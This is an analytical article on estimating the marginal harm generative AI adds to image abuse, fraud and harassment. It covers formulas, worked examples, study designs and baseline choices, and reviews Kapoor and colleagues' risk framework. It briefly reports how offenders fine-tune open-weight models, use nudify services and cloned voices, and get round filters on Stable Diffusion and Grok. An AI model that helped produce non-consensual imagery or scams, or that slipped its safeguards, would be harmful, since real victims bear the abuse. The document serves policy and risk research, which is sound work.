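# Measuring the harm generative AI adds to image abuse, fraud and harassment

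## Image abuse, scams and harassment before and after generative AI

Generative AI is software that learns from very large collections of existing material to produce new images, video, speech or text on request. Some people use it to commit three older kinds of offence. Image abuse is making or sharing sexual pictures of a real person without their consent. Fraud is obtaining money by deception. Harassment is threatening, humiliating or tormenting a person, often online and often together with others. The harm that the technology adds, called its marginal harm, is the harm that occurs while a tool is available minus the harm that would have occurred in the same period without it. To judge that difference, it helps to know how offenders worked before and which parts of their work a generator now does.

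### Fake nudes before 2022

Fake nude photographs are almost as old as photography. In 1862, obscene pictures circulated in Rome showing Marie Sophie, the exiled queen of Naples, naked among cardinals, papal guards and the Pope. Leonardi, in *Lens on Women and Politics*, identifies them as photomontages, allegedly commissioned by agitators for the rival Kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia to ruin her reputation. Marie Sophie was a celebrity who readily sat for photographers, so a forger had far more portraits to work from than a private person of the time would have left.

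Photo-editing programs such as Photoshop later let people do the same work on home computers. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that finding a face and a body that matched and joining them convincingly still took time and experience.

From about 2017, face-swap software automated the work of putting one person's face onto another's, in a photograph or frame by frame in a video. The software learns the face from many pictures. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that users of the forum site Reddit made dozens of fake nudes of famous women this way in December 2017. The users' group attracted more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many members then moved to a site of their own. By 2019, an app that "undressed" women in photographs had about 95,000 active users. It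 did not work on men because it was trained only on pictures of women. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.

These programs were already a crude form of generative AI, so some image abuse before 2022 involved AI. Comparing current tools with Photoshop may therefore give a different estimate of the harm AI adds than comparing them with the face-swap tools of 2020. Offenders could also share or threaten to share a real intimate photograph, which required no forgery, but they had to have one.

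### Scams and harassment by hand

Much fraud by message or telephone relies on impersonation. In phishing, offenders pretend to be a bank, an employer or a delivery firm to obtain a password or a payment. They send the same message to thousands of addresses or tailor it to one person. Telephone scammers pose as a bank's security officer, a tax official or a relative in trouble. Larger groups run call centres with lists of numbers, scripts, and staff who pass promising victims on to more experienced colleagues.

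In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) describe one such industry, romance baiting, in which the offender befriends or courts a stranger for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, many of whom crime syndicates had trafficked into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Operators begin by sending "wrong number" texts or dating-site messages in bulk, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They then talk to the victim daily under an invented persona, following a playbook. Once the victim trusts them, senior staff take over and extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the stages before that handover. Syndicates had standardised this work without AI. One former worker recalled scripted dialogues that operators only had to copy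 and paste.

Harassment by hand includes sending abusive messages, publishing someone's home address, and pile-ons, in which many people attack one target. Simple bots, which post pre-written text from many accounts, increased the scale of harassment well before text generators were widely used. In 2021, attackers carried out "hate raids" on the livestreaming site Twitch, flooding streamers' chats with racist and antisemitic messages. In *Hate Raids on Twitch*, Han, Seering and colleagues (2023) searched two weeks of chat from 9,664 popular channels and found 1,583 bot accounts taking part. The messages were so alike that the researchers could find new bots by searching for near-copies of known messages.

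### What each kind of generator does

An image generator turns a written description, or a photograph plus an instruction, into a new picture. Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the request remains. They can also repaint part of an existing photograph without changing the rest. In image abuse, this replaces cutting and joining photographs and searching for a matching body. Offenders also no longer need a real intimate photograph. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that they can fabricate abusive material from publicly available pictures and produce it again after a platform has removed it.

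Video generators can create new footage, and some can animate a single still photograph, whereas face-swapping needed existing footage. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 items of synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made with AI and without consent, from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan in early 2026. About a third were videos, mostly five to eight seconds long. Fraudsters have more use for live face-swapping than for generated video, because a romance-baiting victim may ask for a video call, for which a syndicate would otherwise need a human stand-in. Gressel and colleagues found that brief face-swapped calls had become routine.

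A voice generator reads any text aloud in a chosen voice, and can copy a particular person's voice from a recording. Impostors used to need a mimic, or a bad phone line to excuse a poor imitation. Now a fraudster can use a cloned voice to pose as a relative or a company director, and a harasser can use one to fake a recording of the victim saying something they never said. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a survey of real-world cases, includes cloned likenesses of school principals and fake recordings in which voice actors seem to read out their own home addresses. The address recordings look like a new form of abuse, though a rare one.

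A text generator, or large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It can replace a scammer's translator, parts of the playbook and some of the typing. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, chiefly to polish drafts, translate, and compose replies based on the conversation so far. Trials of fuller automation were less common, and experienced people still handled the final extraction of money. In harassment, a text generator could word every message differently, which would remove the repetition that exposed the Twitch bots.

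### Hosted models, open-weight models and nudify services

A developer's control over misuse depends on how it distributes the model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer then cannot by default see how people use the model, can do little to stop them altering it, and cannot recall the copies. Users can also turn off a built-in safety filter.

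One important way to alter a finished model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. An illustrator might do this to get a consistent style. In image abuse, people fine-tune models on pornography, or on pictures of one person so that the model reproduces her likeness. The result can be a small add-on file that many others can download and combine with the original model.

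A nudify service requires none of this from its customers. It is a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, often for payment, and the user only has to upload the picture. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers release models, a few sharing platforms distribute them, enthusiasts modify them, and services offer them to people with no technical knowledge. The victim sees only the finished image and may be unable to tell which model produced it, which makes it harder to attribute the harm to one developer's decision.

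Hosting a model does not by itself prevent abuse. Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, answers requests in public on the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that offenders used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and post it somewhere, each separately. On X, one public request to Grok could do all four. The researchers examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image, and estimated that 3% yielded synthetic intimate imagery. Still, xAI can change what Grok will do for all users at once, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

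### Why weapons pose an easier question

Much research on the misuse of AI concerns weapons, and its methods apply only partly to image abuse, fraud and harassment. Researchers studying biological weapons test whether a model would let somebody do what almost nobody can do at present, usually compared with what the same person could find on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant gain in access to the necessary information. Models have improved since then. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the expert report of the same name, records that major developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. All this work concerns uplift, the gain in what an offender can do. Where the background rate of attacks is close to zero and a single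 attack could be a catastrophe, uplift is most of what researchers need to measure.

Fraud, image abuse and harassment are already common. It is easy to show that generative AI helps offenders commit them, but this does little to establish how much harm it adds. A tool might raise the number of offences, let more of them succeed, or make each one worse for the victim. It might also only save the offender time. For example, when a scam worker translates messages with ChatGPT, the syndicate may be reaching Spanish speakers it could not approach before, or it may have had Spanish-speaking staff all along and now need fewer of them. If the syndicate's income is limited by the number of senior people who can close a deal and launder the proceeds, faster conversation by junior staff will add less than the number of those staff suggests.

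Rising totals do not show on their own that generative AI has added harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about cyberattacks, where AI has so far mainly sped up or scaled existing methods, and an increase in observed attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. Counts of fraud and image abuse are ambiguous in the same way, and they can also change because of a new reporting channel or increased publicity.

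### Two intuitions about what AI adds

One common view is that AI adds little harm because editing software and con artists already existed. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven people involved in a face-swap project that officially opposes non-consensual uses. One asked, "Would you blame Photoshop" if a user put somebody's face on another person's body? Others said that the technique was already public and that closing their project would only send users to a rival. This argument is convenient for the people making it, but it has force. If an offender would otherwise have used another method, the offence is a case of substitution and adds no marginal harm unless the AI version hurts the victim more.

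The opposing view is that effort was a barrier, and that removing it changes who offends and against whom. Someone who would never learn Photoshop to humiliate a classmate might upload her picture to an AI tool on impulse. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees partly conceded this. He thought that people who want fake pornography care only about the result, and that technical obstacles would stop many of them. Fake nudes of high-school students, circulated to bully them, were a prevalent pattern among the harassment cases in *Generative AI Misuse*.

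Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the synthetic intimate imagery on the 4chan board depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The comparison is limited because earlier research drew heavily on a site that allowed only celebrity targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule. The classifier that separated celebrities from everyone else also misclassified 12 of 100 test images. On X, Fontana and colleagues report that 22.7% of Grok's targets were private individuals. These figures show that ordinary people are among the victims now, but not how many were victims before, when researchers mostly studied sites devoted to celebrities.

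Much of the disagreement is over how many people wanted to commit an offence but gave up because it was too much trouble. That number probably differs from one harm to another. Romance-baiting syndicates had scripts, staff and strong incentives before ChatGPT appeared, so the effort involved probably deterred few of them. It is more likely to have deterred a teenager with a grudge and no editing skill. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse in 2024. They judged that open-weight models already added considerable risk for fake intimate images, but found the published analysis of spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person) too incomplete to show an increase.

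## What marginal harm is, and what it is not

Marginal harm is the difference between the total harm that occurs when a tool is available and the total that would occur if it were not. Without the tool, offenders, victims, platforms and police might all act differently. Researchers can try to count the harm in the world that actually happens, but they have to estimate the harm in the other, which is called the counterfactual. That includes estimating how many people would have been put off by the effort of offending without the tool.

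The comparison is between a world with the tool and a world without it, and everything else that changed over the period belongs in both, such as a new payment app, a recession, or a police campaign that encourages victims to come forward. Defensive uses of the tool belong only in the world that has it. If a bank uses a text generator to catch scam messages, the losses this prevents reduce the generator's marginal harm, which could in principle be negative.

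Statisticians would call this difference a treatment effect, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the difference between a unit's outcome with the treatment and the same unit's outcome without it. In a randomised trial, the unit is usually a person, and chance decides who gets the AI tool. For a tool already on the market, the unit is a whole population, and there is rarely a similar population without access to compare it with.

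An estimate of marginal harm has to specify the tool, the population, the period, the kind of harm and what "without the tool" means. Levine (2006) illustrates the last point with obesity in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* The number of deaths that eliminating obesity would prevent depends on how people lose the weight, because better diets and widespread liposuction would affect mortality differently. Similarly, a world in which a developer never released an image generator differs from one in which it withdrew the generator after a year, because by then offenders would have learned what such tools can do.

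### A formula for total harm

Total harm can be written as a product of three factors:

H = N × p × s

N is the number of attempts in the period, p is the share of attempts that succeed, and s is the average harm done by one success. The formula assumes nothing about how offenders behave. Attempts times the success rate gives the number of successes, and successes times the average harm gives the total. With a subscript 1 for the world with the tool and 0 for the world without it, marginal harm is:

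N₁ × p₁ × s₁ − N₀ × p₀ × s₀

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for cyberattacks. It splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. This split also helps with fraud and image abuse, because a tool can raise N either by attracting new offenders or by letting existing ones make more attempts. The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then asked experts how AI would change it. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), calls the risk that AI adds "marginal risk". Risk here means expected harm, an average over what might happen. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also recommends expected harm as the basic quantity for judging misuse.

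The factors need a separate definition for each offence. In fraud, an attempt can be a message or a call, a success is a payment, and s is a sum of money. In image abuse, an attempt begins when someone sets out to make a fake, and a success is a finished image that the offender keeps, shares or uses as a threat. Here, s has no natural unit. Researchers who only count incidents implicitly assume that s is the same in both worlds.

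Harassment fits the formula least well, because nearly every abusive message that reaches its target "succeeds", and 500 messages to one person do not do 500 times the harm of one. It makes more sense to treat a whole campaign against a person as one incident and count the number of messages towards its severity. The formula also leaves out harm to people whom no one has attacked, such as a woman who takes her photographs offline as a precaution. An analyst who wants to include that harm has to add it separately.

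### Dividing the added harm between volume and quality

Suppose that, without a text generator, scammers send 10,000 messages a year, 1% of them succeed, and each victim loses $500. With the generator, they send 30,000, and the success rate rises to 1.2% because the messages are better written. The loss per victim stays the same.

| What changes | Attempts | Success rate | Victims | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
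| Nothing (no tool) | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $50,000 |
| Volume only | 30,000 | 1% | 300 | $150,000 |
| Quality only | 10,000 | 1.2% | 120 | $60,000 |
| Both (tool available) | 30,000 | 1.2% | 360 | $180,000 |

The marginal harm is $180,000 minus $50,000, or $130,000. Extra volume alone would have added $100,000 and better quality alone $10,000. The remaining $20,000 comes from the interaction between them, because the higher success rate also applies to the 20,000 additional messages and produces 40 more victims. Economists divide gaps between groups in a similar way. For example, *Empowering women in sustainable agriculture* splits a gap between male and female farmers into parts due to differences in their characteristics, differences in the effects of those characteristics, and the interaction between the two.

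The interaction affects estimates of what a countermeasure would achieve. If an email provider limited scammers to their old 10,000 messages, losses would fall from $180,000 to $60,000, a saving of $120,000. If better warnings brought the success rate back to 1%, losses would fall to $150,000, a saving of $30,000. The two savings add up to $150,000, which is $20,000 more than the generator added, because each includes the $20,000 interaction.

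Murray and colleagues avoid a leftover term by working with ratios. They call the ratio of attempts with and without AI "volume uplift" and the ratio of success rates "efficacy uplift", although both describe attacks by all offenders together, not one offender's gain. In the scam example the ratios are 3 and 1.2, and total harm is multiplied by their product, 3.6. To divide the increase between volume and quality, the researchers calculate Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Volume then accounts for about 86% of the increase and quality for 14%, or roughly $111,500 and $18,500 of the $130,000. This method splits the shared $20,000 by convention, so its result is no more correct than the division that lists the interaction separately.

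The example also assumes that the success rate stays the same as the number of messages triples. It may fall, because scammers presumably start with the most promising targets, and people who receive many scam messages may become more suspicious. If the extra volume lowered the rate to 0.4%, 30,000 messages would produce 120 victims and the marginal harm would be only $10,000. It is therefore risky to apply a success rate measured on a small number of messages to a much larger number.

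### Why AI share gives a different answer

The AI share is the fraction of incidents in which the offender used AI. It is often easier to find than marginal harm, and easy to mistake for it. In a hypothetical country, police record 100 cases of fake intimate images in the year before a nudify service opens and 400 in the year after. Offenders used AI in 380 of the 400. Without the service, cases would still have risen to 150, because more teenagers had phones and more schools reported incidents.

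The marginal harm is 250 cases, which is the 400 that occurred minus the 150 that would have occurred without the service. Treating the 95% AI share as marginal harm would give 380 cases, and a before-and-after comparison would give 300. If the 20 cases without AI would have happened with or without the service, then 130 of the AI cases are substitution, meaning they would otherwise have been committed by other means, and the other 250 are new offending.

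The before-and-after figure is wrong because it treats the earlier year as the counterfactual. Here it is too high. If cases had been on course to fall to 60 without AI, the marginal harm would have been 340 and the figure would have been too low. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that researchers use "baseline" both for an earlier measurement of the same people and for a control group without AI, and warns that the earlier measurement cannot replace the control group.

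Epidemiologists have names for the same distinction. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) calls a patient an etiologic case if the exposure was a cause of the disease. An excess case is a patient who, without the exposure, would not have had the disease by the end of the study. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but some etiologic cases would have developed the disease by then from another cause. In the nudify example, the 380 AI cases correspond to etiologic cases and the 250 to excess cases.

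The phrase "by the end of the study" also matters when an offender would have caused the same harm later without AI. If a scammer uses AI to reach a victim in March but would have reached the same person by hand in November, the loss is marginal harm in a study that ends in June. In a study of the full year, the only marginal harm is whatever harm came from losing the money sooner.

Marginal harm can also be larger than the AI share implies. When a fake nude circulates in a school, classmates may send the victim abusive messages they type themselves. A count of AI incidents would omit those messages, even though nobody would have sent them without the fake.

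### When severity rises and numbers do not

Substitution can add harm even though it adds no incidents. Suppose a telephone scam has 100 victims a year, who lose $500 each. The scammers then replace their human callers with cloned voices in 80 of the cases, and because the calls are more convincing, those victims lose $750 each. There are still 100 victims, but total losses rise from $50,000 to $70,000. Counting only incidents would miss this $20,000 of marginal harm.

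In image abuse, an offender who once made a crude composite might now make a realistic video that more people believe. If each of the 130 substituted cases in the nudify example did 50% more harm than the manual fake it replaced, they would add the equivalent of 65 incidents to the 250 new ones. Severity could also fall if viewers became so used to fakes that they stopped believing them.

### Uplift, total harm and responsibility

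Organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses it for help to people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, applies it to differences between model versions. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect", partly because "uplift" presupposes an improvement that a study may not find.

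Uplift, even when measured well, is only one part of marginal harm. A scammer who can write messages twice as fast might send more of them (raising N), research each target more carefully (raising p), or just work less. Marginal harm also depends on how many offenders adopt the tool. The guidelines distinguish the average effect of offering people access from the effect on those who use it. If one scammer in ten adopts a generator that doubles their output, and all scammers were equally productive before, total attempts rise by 10%.

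Total harm is what victims suffer from an offence, whatever method the offender uses. A country could lose billions to fraud even if AI added almost nothing to the losses, and it would still need the same police officers and victim support. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. For fraud, marginal harm is harder to measure than total harm. Banks and police have records of total losses, though these are incomplete. An estimate of marginal harm is affected by the same gaps and also requires an estimate of what the losses would have been without AI.

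The distinction also affects how developers describe their safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that traditional safety work compares the risk before and after safeguards, while many AI organisations now report the difference from a chosen baseline. If that baseline is already risky, a model can look harmless by this measure even when much risk remains.

Moral responsibility is separate from marginal harm. A man who fakes a nude of a colleague with AI is no less responsible for wronging her if he would otherwise have made an equally damaging picture in Photoshop, even though the tool's marginal harm in that case is zero. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a starker example, in which a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway,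 but most people would say that the drone harmed them. The paper handles such cases by defining harm in terms of whether an action caused an outcome worse than some default, and it acknowledges that people may disagree about what the default should be.

Some critics distrust the whole concept for this reason. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong about companies building advanced AI, objects that institutions use marginal risk to justify unacceptable risk-taking. That complaint is fair when a small marginal risk is used as an excuse, but the calculation should stay the same because a regulator deciding whether to restrict a tool needs to know what the restriction would prevent.

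### An offender with two equally good tools

The definition is awkward when tools can replace each other, because each tool's marginal harm can be zero even when removing all of them would have prevented the harm. Suppose an offender has two free image generators, A and B, that are equally good and equally familiar to him. He uses A to make a fake nude. Without A he would have used B, with the same result, so A's marginal harm is zero. B's is also zero, because he was using A and removing B would have changed nothing. But if neither had existed, he would have given up and made no image.

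A version of this problem arises in law with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) applies the test to a forest fire with two causes, either of which would have been enough to start it. Read naively, the test implies that neither caused the fire. The paper instead asks whether the outcome depends on an event under certain contingencies, such as the absence of the other cause. On that approach, generator A counts as a cause of the fake because the offence would depend on A if B were absent.

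Marginal harm does not need correcting with Shapley values, provided that nobody adds the marginal harms of separate generators to estimate their combined harm. Suppose 100 offences occur when generators A and B are both available, 100 when only one is, and 40 when neither is. Withdrawing either one alone would prevent nothing, so each has a marginal harm of zero, but the pair has a marginal harm of 60. Shapley values would assign 30 offences to each generator. That might be a reasonable way to share the cost of compensating victims, but it would be a poor forecast of what happens when only one generator is withdrawn.

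The opposite error occurs when an offence needs two tools. If a scam works only with both an AI-written script and a cloned voice, removing either tool prevents it, so each tool's marginal harm equals the whole loss. Adding the two figures would count that loss twice. Levine describes the same effect in medicine, where the shares of a disease attributed to single causes usually add up to more than 100%.

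Real tools are seldom perfect substitutes. AI companies make a related argument, that weakening their own safeguards adds little risk once a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if offenders know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. If 100 people each commit one offence with generator A, and 15 of them have never heard of generator B or find it too awkward to use, withdrawing A prevents 15 offences.

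Even a marginal harm of zero may not protect a developer in court. With intimate images, for example, several models can contribute to one victim's harm. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

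### What each kind of study can measure

No common study design measures N, p and s in both worlds. In an offender trial, researchers give only some participants an AI tool and set everyone a task that an offender would face. In a target experiment, they show people AI-made and manually made material and record how many are deceived. Victim surveys sample the population, while complaint counts rely on people who contact the police, a hotline or a bank. Other researchers watch offenders' forums or interview offenders.

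In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as the closure of a service in one country, changes some people's access to a tool but not others'. The researchers compare how harm changes in the two groups. This method comes closest to measuring marginal harm directly, but it usually gives only a total, which the researchers cannot divide into its factors.

The number of attempts is especially hard to measure. As Murray and colleagues found for cyberattacks, offenders disclose little, and mostly their successes, while targets can report only the attacks they notice. Analysts therefore tend to combine an N from one source with a p from another, and the errors multiply. If both are 50% too high, the estimate of total harm is more than twice the true figure.

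| Design | N (attempts) | p (chance of success) | s (harm per success) | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender trials | Attempts per offender, but not the number of offenders | Only if researchers try the results on targets | No | Volunteers doing set tasks may not act like offenders, and the model tested soon goes out of date |
| Target experiments | No | Yes, for AI-made and manual material | Rarely | Participants may be more alert than usual, and a click or a wrong guess stands in for a real loss |
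| Victim surveys | Only attempts that people noticed | Roughly, if the survey asks about failed attempts too | Yes | People forget, and some never learn of the offence or whether it involved AI |
| Complaint counts | No, only reported successes (part of N × p) | No | Reported losses | Many victims do not report, and the share who do can change |
| Offender communities | Visible offenders, posts and requests | Rarely | Indirectly, from the material they share | Private groups stay out of sight, and offenders advertise their successes |
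| Natural experiments | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes; more often the change in N × p or in H | Something else may change at the same time, or offenders may switch to another tool |

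## Compared with what: choosing the baseline

To estimate a tool's marginal harm, an analyst has to compare it with a world without the tool, and has some freedom in choosing that baseline. A new image generator has at least five possible baselines: a world with no digital tools, one with manual methods such as photo editing, one that also has the AI tools that existed before 2022, one that adds hosted models with safeguards, and one that adds the open-weight models people can already download.

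### One image editor, five answers

Suppose a developer publishes a new open-weight image editor in January. Over the next year, 1,000 people in one country become victims of fake intimate images made by any method. An analyst estimates how many victims there would have been under each baseline. The numbers below are invented, and each row also includes the tools in the rows above it.

| Baseline | Victims in the baseline | Difference from 1,000 | What the difference measures |
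|---|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 10 | 990 | Digital technology as a whole |
| Manual methods, including photo editing | 200 | 800 | All AI image tools |
| AI tools from before 2022 | 500 | 500 | AI image tools released since 2022 |
| Hosted models with safeguards | 600 | 400 | Recent open-weight models as a group |
| Open-weight models already released | 980 | 20 | This editor |

Without digital tools, a forger needs a darkroom and printed photographs of the victim, and can't spread the result on social networks. Face-swap apps let people make forgeries without the skill that photo-editing software requires. Hosted models add only 100 victims because they refuse most sexual requests. Existing open-weight models can do almost everything the new editor can, so withholding it would spare only the 20 people whose abusers found the older models too awkward to use.

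Only the 20 is the marginal harm of the editor. The larger figures cover groups of tools that include it, so anyone who attributes them to the editor alone is blaming its developer for what others released. Two campaigners could quote 800 and 20 about the same product, and both figures would be correctly calculated. The developer needs the 20 to decide whether to publish, while a parliament considering a law on all AI image tools needs the 800 or the 500.

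The figure for hosted models depends on how well their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted release is safe, because users can often get round the restrictions. If the safeguards on the hosted models in the example were as weak as Grok's have sometimes been, that baseline might be 800 victims instead of 600. With the total still at 1,000, the contribution of open-weight models would fall by half, from 400 to 200, even though those models had not changed.

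It is also better to state the difference as a number of victims than as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An extra 2% means 20 people here, but it could mean many thousands in a count of fraud victims.

### What analysts compare with in practice

Official definitions can leave the choice of baseline open. In a 2024 report ordered by the US president, NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, defined the marginal risk of open-weight models as the risk they add compared with the risk from "non-open foundation models or from other technologies more generally". Under that definition, the answer in the editor example could be either 400 or 800.

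Murray and colleagues compared a baseline of little or no AI use with a world in which every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully. One scenario involves business email compromise, in which a fraudster uses a company's email to obtain money, often by posing as an executive or a supplier. Some fraudsters adopt AI late or never, so this comparison is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* bases its baseline on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. Phishing has a long enough record for this to work, but the pre-ChatGPT record is aging, and payment systems and email filters have changed since.

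AI companies have written their own rules, mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. A 2025 survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, shows how much their baselines differ. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when first assessing a model, before taking safeguards into account. Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. Microsoft and Amazon also compared their models with what was already available.

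*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, reviewed such policies and found that developers specified the baseline inconsistently. It distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as one with only 2023 technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already released.

For image abuse, 2023 is too late to count as "pre-AI". Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. According to Kapoor and colleagues, users easily got round its filters, and pornography made with its offshoots, including images resembling real people, spread quickly. A 2023 baseline already includes this material, so almost any later image editor will appear to add little harm.

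### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues introduced the best-known method for assessing marginal risk, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They designed it to assess what open-weight models add to the risk from hosted models and older technology. Its six steps are easiest to follow in their analysis of digitally altered intimate images.

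1. *Threat identification.* The analyst describes the misuse, the people who would commit it and their resources. Here they are individuals and online groups who target people they know as well as public figures.
2. *Existing risk.* The analyst establishes how much of the harm occurs without open-weight models. People already used Photoshop, face-swapping software and automated services on Telegram.
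3. *Existing defences.* Platforms could remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated removals across several of them. Some open-source projects discouraged misuse of their software, but people had other ways to get it.
4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst now compares the new tool with that starting point. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the result, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop. They can also remove restrictions that a hosted service could enforce.
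5. *Ease of defence.* The analyst considers which new defences could follow. Many image generators ran on a laptop or even a phone, so stopping their spread was not feasible. Acting against models tailored for abuse, and against distribution of the images, was.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* Better safeguards in future models would not affect those already released, and offenders could move to small or encrypted platforms.

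Existing defences are the easiest part of the baseline to overlook. A text generator may write a persuasive phishing email, but if spam filters block it as readily as a hand-written one, more attempts may not lead to greater losses.

Kapoor and colleagues scored one published analysis for each of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing showed that language models could write personalised emails, but did not test whether the emails would get past the protections built into email services and operating systems. A 2023 report by Lakatos on "undressing" services linked their growth to open-weight models, but did not compare these with hosted models or Photoshop, or examine existing defences. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 analysis of voice cloning stated its threat and assumptions clearly, but barely compared the technology with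 alternatives. The other incomplete analyses concerned cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons.

The exception was a 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues. It measured the baseline, finding that less than 1% of the material on dedicated forums was both photorealistic and computer-generated. It also examined the legal and technical defences and explained where each fell short. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis may still be sound, but it cannot show on its own that open-weight models have increased the risk to society.

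### Two verdicts from 2024 and what has happened since

Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had free tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models for it, and defenders could run the same models with better access to their own systems. For altered intimate images, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be considerable and saw few promising defences.

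The verdict on intimate images rests on ease of use and a number of documented cases. Kapoor and colleagues did not estimate how many of the victims would have escaped if offenders had only had the older tools, so their evidence is strong on uplift but weaker on marginal harm. Their framework requires evidence of marginal risk but not such an estimate, and it does not specify how much evidence is enough. They acknowledge other limits, including that the framework cannot weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or cover risks nobody has thought of.

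Both verdicts describe early 2024. The low one assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI agents that can find previously unknown flaws in software, and warned that tools built for defenders may also help attackers. The low verdict should therefore not be quoted as describing current models. The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report left the marginal cybersecurity risk "unclear", but suggested that the largest near-term gain for attackers might be in phishing and other deception. By contrast, NTIA agreed that people were already using open-weight models to make intimate images.

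Most recently, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a developer that itself releases open-weight models. They keep the central comparison and count a model as adding minimal risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also complain that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

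Their main revision is that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm a model will cause, because others can alter it afterwards. They want developers to test what a well-resourced group could do by fine-tuning the weights, and to test again after any material change to the training, tools or form of release. This matters for image abuse, where the harmful version may be an add-on that a stranger publishes months later. Their detailed limits cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation, but not image abuse.

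### The moving-baseline objection

Much of the recent criticism accepts that analysts should compare a tool with something, and objects to letting that something move. The argument has five premises:

1. Reviewers judge each release by the harm it adds to what existing tools already allow.
2. They approve a release if the addition is small.
3. An approved tool stays in use and becomes part of the baseline for the next release.
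4. The small additions accumulate.
5. Nobody sets a limit on the total.

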